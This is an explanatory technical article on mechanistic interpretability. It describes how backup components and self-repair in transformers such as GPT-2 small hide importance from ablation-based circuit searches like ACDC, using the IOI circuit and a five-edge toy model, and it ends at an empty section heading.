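# Edge attribution patching and automated circuit search when backup components compensate for ablation

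## Circuits, edges and backup components

A transformer language model takes a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, the logit, for every token that could come next. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain such computations in terms of the model's internal parts. It usually does so by finding circuits. A circuit is a subset of those parts, and of the connections between them, that carries out a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Researchers first traced circuits by hand. Automated circuit searches now do part of this work. They score the connections inside the model, which number in the tens of thousands even in a small model, and keep those that appear to support the behaviour.

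Manual and automated circuit searches both depend on ablation, which means disabling part of a model and measuring how the output changes. In transformers, the size of that change is often a poor measure of the part's importance, because other components can compensate for the loss. These backup components contribute little or nothing to a behaviour in the intact model, where nothing is ablated, but supply much of the missing contribution once another component is removed. This effect, called compensation or self-repair, can make the ablated component look less important than it is, while the backup can look irrelevant when measured in the intact model.

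### The residual stream and its edges

A transformer is a stack of layers, each with several attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position separately. GPT-2 small, the model used in much circuit research, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. At every token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Each head or MLP computes a vector from the stream and adds it back. After the last layer, the model rescales the stream (LayerNorm) and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to obtain the logits. Work on circuit search takes this description from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

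Every component adds its output to the stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of everything that earlier components wrote. A head in layer 9 therefore receives the output of a head in layer 2 as one term of its input, even if nothing in between used it. For this reason, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, follow earlier work in connecting distant layers as well as neighbouring ones. They treat the model as a directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way connections without loops, whose nodes are the input, the components and the final output. An edge carries one component's output into another component's input or into the final output. They count about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small at the level of heads and MLPs.

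The graph also fixes what counts as a direct effect. A component's direct effect is what it adds straight to the output, along its own edge to the output. Its total effect is the change in the output after all later components have reacted as well. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair as the gap between these two quantities:

self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the ablated head's direct effect)

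Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The ablation removes a direct effect of about 0.5, so the rest of the model has made up about 0.3.

### Clean prompts, corrupted prompts and patching

To study a behaviour, researchers choose a clean prompt on which it occurs and a matched corrupted prompt on which it does not. A standard clean prompt is "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) corrupt such prompts by replacing the names with three unrelated ones, so that the sentence stays grammatical but no name is the right answer.

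The usual measure of the behaviour is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 on it over 100,000 examples. The subtraction cancels out anything that raises both logits equally, such as a component that only predicts that some name comes next. The logit difference is also nearly linear in the residual stream, so a component that adds one unit in favour of "Mary" raises it by about one unit, regardless of what the other components add. The same addition can change a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. A weakness of the logit difference is that it can rise only because the logit of the wrong answer fell, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*.

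The basic experiment, activation patching, uses two prompts and a measure of the model's output. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its internal values, then runs it on the other prompt and replaces one value with the saved one partway through. The rest of the computation proceeds as usual, and the researcher records how the output changed. Testing each value requires a new forward pass, which is one complete run of the model from input to output.

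Noising copies corrupted values into a clean run and tests whether the original values were necessary for the behaviour. Denoising copies clean values into a corrupted run and tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric. If either of two components is enough for the behaviour, noising one of them changes nothing because the other still works, while denoising either one restores the behaviour. Denoising can miss components too, because the clean value of a late component already reflects the computation upstream of it, so denoising that component alone can restore the behaviour without revealing anything about the earlier steps.

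Ablation commonly replaces an activation with zero, its average over many prompts, or its value on a corrupted prompt. The last of these is also called noising. Zero is the crudest choice because it removes everything a component does, including work unrelated to the behaviour under study. Wang and colleagues also found that it gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation as a constant background. Using a corrupted prompt is more selective. For example, patching from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in" changes the landmark but not the language or the kind of answer required.

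The last choice is how much to replace. Patching a component changes its output for every later component at once. Patching an edge changes it for one receiver only, while all other receivers still get the original value; the general technique of restricting a patch to chosen routes is path patching. For a single edge E, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, write the measured effect as

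| L(x_clean | do(E = e_corr)) − L(x_clean) |

where L is the measure of the behaviour, x_clean is the clean prompt, e_corr is the edge's value on the corrupted prompt, and "do" marks an intervention that forces the edge to take that value. The outer bars discard the sign. With the sign kept, the formula also separates edges whose removal lowers the measure from edges whose removal raises it.

### What a search returns

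Conmy and colleagues describe circuit research as a sequence of steps. Researchers pick a behaviour, a set of prompts and a measure, decide how finely to divide the model, then patch repeatedly and discard whatever does not matter. Only the patching is automated. It produces a list of edges, either those whose scores pass a threshold or the k with the highest scores, which together form the proposed circuit. A person still has to work out what each part does. On prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where a sensible completion is a number above 17, their algorithm kept only 68 of the 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

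Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. A circuit is faithful if, with everything outside it ablated, it performs the behaviour about as well as the whole model. It is complete if the circuit and the model still behave alike when the same components are removed from both. It is minimal if it contains nothing irrelevant to the behaviour.

Compensation complicates the idea that a behaviour has one minimal circuit. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has two identical, separate circuits running in parallel, whose results pass through a logical OR. Either circuit alone is faithful, so a researcher looking for the smallest faithful explanation would stop after finding one. But if that circuit is removed from the model, the behaviour survives, which the explanation cannot account for. Their formal test of minimality therefore includes a component if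 removing it affects the behaviour after some other set of components has been removed. Both circuits pass this test. A search that scores each edge in the intact model would miss this, because it never measures the effect of removing the second circuit once the first is gone.

Real backup components usually replace only part of what was lost, so they only approximate a logical OR. Heimersheim and Nanda still recommend thinking of them as OR gates, but concede that they fit poorly with existing attempts to define a circuit. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three heads in GPT-2 small that do most to write the correct name. The logit difference fell by only 0.28 from 2.57, because documented backup heads made up for the removal. They conclude that a circuit can explain the intact model faithfully yet be incomplete under the intervention used to test it.

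Researchers disagree about how much this should worry anyone running a search. Rushing and Nanda argue that an important component still stands out after self-repair shrinks its measured effect, because a search only has to separate important components from unimportant ones, a few components matter far more than the rest, and self-repair is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly argue that if the backup restores 0.7 of the original contribution, as one earlier experiment found, the remaining 0.3 is normally still visible. This argument is reasonable for the primary component, which does the work in the intact model, but it doesn't apply to the backup, whose own effect in the intact model may be zero. Rushing and Nanda also concede that self-repair is sometimes complete or even overshoots, and that a search may misclassify components of borderline importance.

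### A model with five edges

A very small model makes these effects exact. It is an invention for illustration, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic short, and it describes no trained network. It has an input signal s, one primary component, one backup component and an output:

- input: s = 1 on the clean prompt, s = 0 on the corrupted prompt
- primary: p = s
- backup: b = 1.4 × s × max(0, 0.5 − p)
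- output: y = p + b

The output y represents the logit difference. Five edges connect the nodes: input→primary, input→backup, primary→backup, primary→output and backup→output. The primary passes the signal on. The backup produces output only when the signal is present and the primary's output is below 0.5.

On the clean prompt, p is 1, so the term max(0, 0.5 − 1) is 0, which makes b 0 and y 1. On the corrupted prompt, s is 0, so p, b and y are all 0. Because both components output 0 on the corrupted prompt, zero-ablating either one is the same as replacing its output with its corrupted value.

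Ablating the primary component sets p to 0 for everything downstream. The backup then computes 1.4 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.7, so the output falls from 1 to 0.7, a drop of 0.3. Ablating the backup alone changes nothing because it was contributing nothing. Ablating both brings the output to 0, a drop of 1.0. The separate drops add up to 0.3, so the other 0.7 of the joint drop appears only when both components are ablated.

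The table compares these results with those for noising one edge at a time. The drop is positive if the output fell below its clean value of 1 and negative if it rose above that value.

| Replaced by its corrupted value | p entering the backup | p entering the output | b entering the output | y | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| primary component | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
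| backup component | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| both components | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| input→primary | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| input→backup | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| primary→backup | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 | −0.7 |
| primary→output | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| backup→output | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The rows for the primary component and the edge primary→output differ because ablating the component also cuts its edge to the backup. If only primary→output is cut, the backup still receives p = 1 and stays at 0, so the whole output disappears. If the component is ablated, the backup receives p = 0 and supplies 0.7. The drop of 1.0 from cutting the edge is the primary's direct effect, and the drop of 0.3 from ablating the component is its total effect. By Rushing and Nanda's formula, self-repair is −0.3 − (−1.0) = 0.7. An experiment that cuts only the edge to the output would find no compensation in this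 model.

Noising input→primary has the same effect as ablating the primary, 0.3, because without its input the primary sends 0 to both the output and the backup. Noising primary→backup raises the output to 1.7, because the output still receives the full p = 1 from the primary while the backup receives 0 and adds 0.7. The sign of this effect means that the edge normally lowers the output, in this model by keeping the backup inactive.

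The backup scores 0 as a whole component, and so do both edges that carry its contribution, input→backup and backup→output. A unit wired into the model in the same places that always outputs 0 would also score 0 in all three tests, so these rows don't distinguish it from a working backup. Gong and colleagues prove more generally that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same derivative of the output and the same ablation effect in the intact model, and still differ once the primary is removed.

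This example also illustrates the conflict between faithfulness and completeness. If the circuit consists of input→primary and primary→output, and we noise the other three edges, it outputs 1, the same as the full model, so it is perfectly faithful. But it is incomplete, because when we remove the primary from both, the circuit outputs 0 and the full model outputs 0.7.

In real models, a circuit's measured faithfulness also depends on whether edges or components are ablated. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) tests the published IOI circuit by ablating either every component outside it or every edge outside it, and reports substantially higher faithfulness percentages for edge ablation. The comparison concerns a whole circuit and does not isolate compensation as the cause of the difference. Still, a faithfulness figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether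 edges or components were ablated.

### How realistic is a dormant backup?

The invented backup does nothing as p falls from 1 to 0.5 and begins to respond only below that threshold. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that compensation works like this. They argue that the compensating units are already active in the clean model, where they oppose the primary's signal, and that ablating the primary releases this opposition without switching anything on.

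An example from Rushing and Nanda shows how such a mechanism differs from a dormant backup. An early component adds 1 to a logit, and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. Ablating the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. As in the five-edge model, the direct effect is 1.0, the total effect is 0.3 and the self-repair is 0.7. But here, ablating the later component in the intact model raises the logit by 0.7, so an ordinary test detects it.

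To tell the two mechanisms apart, Ahmad and colleagues weakened the primary's signal in graded steps. The response of a unit with a threshold should stay flat and then bend, while the response of a unit that constantly opposes the primary should follow a straight line. They tested 81 downstream units in four models from different families, on a task of judging statements true or false. Of these, 68 had a reliable slope, and lines fitted to three signal strengths predicted the strengths in between fairly well. Fifty-two of the 68 opposed the primary's signal and 16 reinforced it. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads their method could test also responded along a straight line, and all seven opposed the signal. They note that the fit shows a smooth response but does not rule out other smooth curves. Their evidence outside the IOI circuit comes from one task, and mostly from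 units much smaller than a head.

Their argument also implies that different kinds of ablation may trigger different amounts of compensation. If the primary's signal can take intermediate values, then zero, mean and corrupted-value ablation set it to different values. In the five-edge model, replacing p with its mean over equal numbers of clean and corrupted prompts sets it to 0.5, exactly at the threshold. The backup stays at 0 and does not compensate, so the output falls to 0.5 and the measured drop is 0.5 instead of 0.3.

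The shape of the backup's response matters most for gradient-based methods, which measure how the output reacts to very small changes around the clean state. A backup with a linear response reacts to a small reduction in the primary's signal, while the invented backup does not react until half of the signal is gone. The five-edge model is therefore a deliberately hard case. Compensation in trained models probably mixes several mechanisms, some of which need no backup component. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that the final LayerNorm accounts for perhaps 30 percent of self-repair, because ablating a head tends to shrink the residual stream and LayerNorm then scales up what is left.

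## The backup heads in GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit

Compensation became a known problem for circuit research in 2022, when Wang and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their indirect object identification (IOI) circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, including eight backup heads that matter mainly when other heads are missing. Later researchers test automated searches against this circuit, so which heads it includes and how the backup heads were identified both matter.

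### How the circuit chooses the name

An attention head produces its output in two steps. It first compares a query vector from the current token position with a key vector from each position up to that point, and attends more to the positions that match better. It then copies a transformed version of the information at those positions into the residual stream at the current position. An ablation elsewhere in the model can therefore change a head's output by changing where it attends or what information it copies.

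Together, the 26 heads find the names in the sentence, rule out any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues sort the heads into seven roles. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, with both numbers counted from zero. The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject of the second clause, here "John".

| Role | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
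| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first "John" and also signal a repeat |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
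| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little in the intact model and more once the name movers are gone |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching. They replaced one head's output at a time with its value on a prompt containing three unrelated names, held every other attention head at its clean value, and let the MLPs recompute. The direct effect measured this way covers slightly more than the single edge from the head to the output, because it includes the head's contribution through MLPs.

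Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. Wang and colleagues tested whether the first three heads copy names in general by computing what each would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. The negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to names but lower the logits of those names.

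The four S-inhibition heads, one step before the name movers, shape the name movers' queries by passing on two signals, the name to avoid and the position to avoid. Wang and colleagues reversed these signals by patching in outputs from altered sentences, and found that the position signal had the larger effect. Reversing both changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the logit for "John" was now higher than the logit for "Mary" by almost as much as it had been lower before.

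The circuit contains no MLPs, although the model needs them for this task. Removing any single MLP after the first did little damage, but removing all of these together brought the logit difference down to −1.1. Ablating MLPs one at a time can therefore also hide their importance as a group, independently of the backup heads.

### The knockout that exposed the backup heads

Most roles in the circuit have several heads, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers. They removed all three known ones at once, replacing each head's output with its average over three-name prompts built from the same sentence template. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent, even though these heads had the largest direct effects in favour of "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues later measured a fall of about 11 percent.

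Wang and colleagues then repeated the path patching with the name movers still removed. Heads that had slightly raised the logit difference before the knockout were now the main contributors. The two negative heads lowered the logit difference less than before, and head 10.7 even raised it. Wang and colleagues kept the eight heads that had a positive effect above 2 percent and no other role in the circuit. They call this choice arbitrary and say the exact selection makes little difference to how the circuit behaves.

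The same procedure works on the five-edge model. With the primary removed, cutting backup→output lowers the output from 0.7 to 0, so the backup's measured effect rises from 0 to 0.7, far above a 2 percent threshold.

The backup heads are a mixed group, and their shared label reflects how Wang and colleagues selected them more than what they do. Only four (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) closely resemble name movers in what they attend to and what they write. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both. Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John", and 9.7 attends to the second.

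The model's architecture also limits which of the eight backup heads can compensate. All heads in a layer read the residual stream before any of them writes to it. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and one layer before 10.0, so removing the name movers cannot change what they compute. Their measured effect can change only because later MLPs or the final LayerNorm process the same output differently. For the same reason, the four backup heads in layer 10 can respond to the loss of 9.6 and 9.9 but not to the loss of 10.0. A search that misses 9.0 or 9.7 has missed a head on the published list, but these two heads do not change their own output to compensate for the loss.

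The discovery also depended on a person already knowing what to look for. Wang and colleagues removed those three heads together because they had worked out that all three did the same job. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) attribute the backups' low scores to a negative interaction effect and point out that this kind of guided search over combinations does not scale.

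### Negative heads that stop suppressing the answer

Wang and colleagues could not explain how the compensation arises. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found part of the answer in *Copy Suppression*, a study of negative head 10.7. They found that the head mainly suppresses predictions that merely repeat an earlier word, both on ordinary text and on IOI prompts. Given "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier components predict "love" again. In response to that prediction, head 10.7 attends back to "love" in the text and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. When McDougall and colleagues disabled everything the head does except this behaviour, 76.9 percent of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

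On an IOI prompt, the sequence runs as follows:

1. The name movers in layer 9 write "Mary" into the residual stream as a likely next word.
2. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 respond to that prediction, attend back to "Mary" in the prompt and lower its logit.
3. If an ablation removes the name movers, the prediction weakens, the negative heads attend to "Mary" less, and they take less away from its logit.

McDougall and colleagues tested the link between the name movers and the negative heads by changing only what the negative heads receive from the name movers, replacing it with values from three-name prompts. Both heads' extra attention to "Mary" over "John" nearly disappeared, falling to 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

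They then compared each downstream head's direct contribution to the logit difference before and after ablating name movers. A head's share of self-repair is its own change divided by the sum of all the changes. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together accounted for 39 percent. The experiment may have removed all three name movers, as the main text states, or only those in layer 9, the only ones mentioned in the caption of the results plot. The figure also applies only to this task. Still, a large part of the self-repair in the best-known example of backup behaviour comes from two already active heads opposing the answer less, as in Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu's account of compensation, rather than from backups taking over.

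The negative heads also compensate for each other. When head 10.7 suppresses a word, head 11.10 receives a weaker prediction of that word and suppresses it less. Ablating 10.7 therefore makes 11.10 suppress more. McDougall and colleagues estimate that this compensation accounts for up to half of 10.7's indirect effect on the model's loss (its average prediction error). Single ablations can therefore understate the effect of components that work against a behaviour, as well as those that support it.

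### Backup heads that change what they attend to

The other heads that compensate do not strongly lower the logit of "Mary" in the intact model, but they start to raise it after the ablation. McDougall and colleagues traced this to a change in attention. In the intact model, the name movers' output makes the backup heads attend less to the name that the name movers have copied. Without that output, the backups attend to the name more and copy more of it. As evidence, they used the model's weights to calculate, for 141 names, whether a name written by a name mover would increase or decrease each later head's attention to that name. It tended to increase the negative heads' attention and decrease the backups'.

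It is less clear what the backup heads respond to. McDougall and colleagues took the signal reaching the backups' queries and removed the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the logit of "Mary". Most backups still contributed about as much as before. Some other part of the name movers' output must be keeping their contributions small, and nobody has identified it. Even the attention of head 10.7 depends slightly more on the rest of the name movers' output than on the "Mary" part, so copy suppression in its simplest form does not fully explain the negative heads either.

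Rushing and Nanda suggest that the name movers and their backups may be the same kind of head. On general text, they saw backup heads moving names with nothing ablated. The backups also began to move names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. These results fit a speculative idea they call the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, many layers contain heads capable of the same task. The first head to detect that the task is needed performs it, and its output signals to later heads that the task is done. If that head is ablated, the next capable head can perform the task because it doesn't receive this signal.

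They also give evidence against the hypothesis. In their experience, induction heads and previous token heads do not seem to have this kind of backup, and circuits with several dependent stages do not fit the hypothesis well. But if it is right for name moving, then "backup" describes a head's role on a particular set of prompts, and a search on other prompts might find the same head moving names in the intact model.

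### LayerNorm as a source of compensation

The compensation that comes from the final LayerNorm requires no other component to respond. LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a scale S that is proportional to the stream's length. A head that contributes strongly to the right answer usually writes in a direction that other components are writing in too, so the stream tends to be shorter without it, and the new scale S′ is smaller than S. For a head after which only the final LayerNorm can react, Rushing and Nanda derive

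change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of that, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The 2 percent rescaling offsets more than a third of the expected drop because it applies to the whole logit, not just the head's contribution.

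Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for a late head in Pythia-160M, a small open model. They chose this head because it shows the effect well, and they looked at the 2 percent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. When they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, the ratio exceeded 1 on about 91 percent of these tokens. The share was about 99 percent with mean ablation and 100 percent with zero ablation. The amount of compensation measured therefore depends on the type of ablation, even when no head or MLP reacts.

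Their estimate that LayerNorm offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect is a rough guide. They capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 because uncapped values were too extreme to average. They describe the result as an indication of direction. The estimate also comes from general text and several models, so it cannot be added to the 39 percent that McDougall and colleagues attribute to the negative heads on IOI prompts.

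### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that compensation came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for compensation, although it may still have contributed in GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues had set out to automate ablation studies with an algorithm similar to that of Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, and began to study compensation when they looked at how the network changed under repeated ablations.

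Their experiment used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time, replacing its output with its output on other prompts from the dataset, and tracked the logit of the token to which the intact model gave the highest probability. On most prompts and in most layers, the ablation lowered that logit by less than the layer's direct effect, even though it also disrupted any later layers that use the layer's output.

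In one example, they ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed more to the answer while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect. Many late MLP layers lower the logit of the most likely token in the intact model, and after the ablation they lowered it less, much as the negative heads do in GPT-2 small.

McGrath and colleagues measured the overall response by summing the changes in direct effect across all later layers and comparing the sum with the direct effect of the ablated attention layer. In the middle layers, the response restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. A regression line had a slope below 1 for every layer past layer 13, so compensation there was partial on average. The fit was closest at layer 23 of 32, where the regression explained 92 percent of the variance, but almost all of the response at that layer came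 from MLPs lowering the answer's logit less. The 70 percent also combines this MLP effect with that of backup components, so it doesn't measure how much backup components restore on their own.

### How partial and noisy the repair is

Because removing a whole attention layer is drastic and factual prompts are a narrow set, Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads on general text. For Pythia-1B, their main example, they used one million tokens from The Pile, its training dataset. They ran similar tests on other Pythia models, GPT-2 models and Llama-7B. In these models, other components compensated for the loss of many later-layer heads, but on average only partially.

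Compensation varied widely around these averages. Rushing and Nanda plotted the results of ablating the same head in Pythia-410M on 5,000 individual tokens. The rest of the model made up for almost none of the head's direct effect on some tokens, most of it on others, and sometimes more than all of it, so that the model did better without the head. For some heads with large direct effects, those effects had no clear relation to the results of ablation. Rushing and Nanda had suspected that the noise in McGrath and colleagues' results came from ablating entire layers, but it persisted when they ablated single heads.

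The fraction restored depends on the head and the token, so 70 percent cannot serve as a correction factor. A researcher who measures a drop of 0.3 cannot assume that the true contribution was 1.0. Rushing and Nanda explicitly reject the idea that all late heads are repaired by 70 percent.

The neurons that compensate for an ablated head also vary. The last MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet in more than 40 percent of cases a single neuron made up for at least 10 percent of the ablated head's direct effect. That neuron often differs from one prompt to the next. In a test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators for more than 16 percent of the tokens. A search that treats each MLP layer as one component cannot distinguish these neurons, and averaging over prompts may hide them further.

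### Why partial repair does not reveal the backup

Heimersheim and Nanda argue that a primary component stays visible, but they rely on McGrath and colleagues' figure of 70 percent, which comes from whole layers in a different model. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small, they saw a drop of only 5 percent, so a search that measured the group's total effect could easily have underrated it. The name movers stood out because path patching held the other heads fixed and so measured their direct effects. McGrath and colleagues warn that total effects do not fully reflect how the intact network computes its answer, so a search that ranks components by them has the same limitation.

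The backup may be hidden even when the primary stays visible. Suppose we weaken the repair in the five-edge model by changing the factor 1.4 in the backup's formula to 0.8. The backup then restores 0.4, and the primary's total effect rises from 0.3 to 0.6, but the backup's effect in the intact model is still 0. The amount a backup restores determines how visible the primary is, but not whether an ablation of the intact model can detect a dormant backup.

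GPT-2 small's backup heads have a small effect even when the name movers are intact, so a search with a lower threshold might find some of them. It would also find any other head with an equally small effect, and you could not tell from the scores alone which of them compensate. Wang and colleagues could tell them apart only by removing the name movers and measuring again.

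## ACDC: removing edges one at a time

Automated Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests edges one at a time, and every edge it removes stays removed for the rest of the search. Its later tests therefore run on a model with parts already missing, as in Wang and colleagues' second round of path patching. This means ACDC can detect some compensation, but how much depends on the order of the tests and on a threshold that the researcher chooses.

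### The algorithm

ACDC normally judges a circuit by its KL divergence from the full model, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero if the circuit and the model give every possible next token the same probability, and positive otherwise. With G for the full model and H for the current circuit, the search runs as follows:

1. Start with H equal to G, so that the circuit contains every edge.
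2. Visit the nodes from the output back to the input, so that each node's turn comes after the turns of all the nodes that read from it.
3. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time. Give the edge its value from the corrupted prompt, keep all earlier removals in place, and run the model again. Call this smaller circuit H_new.
4. If D(G‖H_new) − D(G‖H) < τ, where D is the KL divergence and τ the threshold, remove the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
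5. Stop after the last node and return the edges that remain.

A lower τ keeps more edges. The rule limits how much each removal adds to the divergence, but not the total, so many small increases can add up.

ACDC runs a separate forward pass for each edge it tests. One IOI run on GPT-2 small took eight minutes on a single A100 GPU, and runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. Syed and colleagues suggest first discarding most edges with a faster gradient-based method, then running ACDC on the rest.

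### Results on known circuits

Conmy and colleagues tested whether ACDC recovers circuits that people had already worked out. For IOI they used 50 prompts from one sentence template, with three-name prompts as the corrupted versions. At τ = 0.0575 the search returned nine attention heads, all of them among the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit. The nine include name movers and S-inhibition heads and are enough to complete the task. Conmy and colleagues' appendix lists previous token heads among the nine in one place and among the missing heads in another.

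They also varied τ and compared the edges ACDC kept with those of each known circuit. The table gives the area under the resulting ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect recovery and about 0.5 for random selection. In the docstring task, a four-layer model completes Python documentation with the right variable name. The Tracr models are transformers compiled from written programs, so their circuits are known exactly. The task metric is the logit difference for IOI and docstrings, a probability difference for Greater-Than (the task with the years of a war), and the distance from the correct output for Tracr.

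| Task | KL, corrupted values | Task metric, corrupted values | KL, zeros | Task metric, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 | 0.447 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 | 0.491 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 | 0.929 |
| Tracr, proportion | – | 0.679 | – | 1.000 |
| Tracr, reverse | – | 0.200 | – | 1.000 |

With KL divergence and corrupted values, ACDC beat two older pruning methods on all three language tasks, but it did not win in every setting. On IOI with the logit difference, for example, one of the older methods scored 0.836 and ACDC scored 0.589. The well-known Greater-Than run, whose 68 edges all belonged to the known circuit, used the probability difference, with which ACDC scores below 0.5 when averaged over thresholds. A well-chosen threshold can therefore give a clean circuit even in a setting that is unreliable overall.

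In the docstring task, the threshold determined whether the search found a minor component. At τ = 0.095 it kept 34 edges and missed head 1.2, which the researchers who first described the circuit had called supporting but non-essential. At τ = 0.005 it kept 258 edges, including those of head 1.2. The smaller circuit included the main heads, but its average logit difference was −1.7, compared with 0.48 for the full model, so it favoured the wrong variable name. The circuit found by hand did about as badly, at −1.6.

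Conmy and colleagues warn that circuits found by hand probably contain unnecessary edges and lack some important ones. The known IOI circuit poses a further difficulty because eight of its 26 heads are backups. A search that discards them as inactive gets a lower score even though it has applied its rule correctly.

### Negative heads and backup heads

ACDC had trouble recovering the negative name movers, which lower the logit of the correct name. If a higher logit difference counts as a better score, removing a negative head's edges improves the score, so those edges always meet the condition for removal. In their IOI experiments with this metric, Conmy and colleagues recovered no negative heads at any threshold. Some of the IOI circuits found by optimising the logit difference reached values above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model.

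KL divergence penalizes any shift in the output, even one towards the right answer, so it favors keeping negative heads. The effect is small, however. The negative heads 10.7 and 11.10 appeared only at very low thresholds, such as τ = 0.00398, where the search kept 443 of 32,923 edges. That circuit also included several heads that are not in the published circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11.

Conmy and colleagues do not discuss the backup name movers, but their rule implies that ACDC should remove most of them. The heads that can respond to the loss of a name mover all sit in later layers, so ACDC tests their edges to the output while the name movers are still working. These heads contribute little at that point, and any threshold above that contribution removes the edges.

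### ACDC on the five-edge model

The five-edge model has a single number as its output, so here the distance |y − 1| from the full model's output takes the place of KL divergence. With τ = 0.2, ACDC makes five tests:

| Edge tested | Output without it | Increase in distance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| backup→output | 1 | 0 | remove |
| primary→output | 0 | 1.0 | keep |
| primary→backup | 1 | 0 | remove |
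| input→backup | 1 | 0 | remove |
| input→primary | 0 | 1.0 | keep |

The search returns input→primary and primary→output. This circuit reproduces the output of 1 exactly and leaves out the backup.

Two of the five results differ from the same edges' scores in the intact model. Noising primary→backup raises the intact model's output to 1.7 but changes nothing in the ACDC run, because the backup is no longer connected to the output. Noising input→primary lowers the output by only 0.3 in the intact model but by the full 1.0 in the ACDC run, because nothing can compensate any more. Because ACDC removed the backup first, the primary path looks as important as it is, but none of the tests detects the backup's ability to take over.

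Matching the full model's output works in this example, but Conmy and colleagues found it unstable on IOI. In one run of an early version, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0. Once this difference exceeds the full model's, removing a component that raises it brings the circuit closer to the target, so the search may discard a component it would have kept a few steps earlier.

### How a backup can replace the primary

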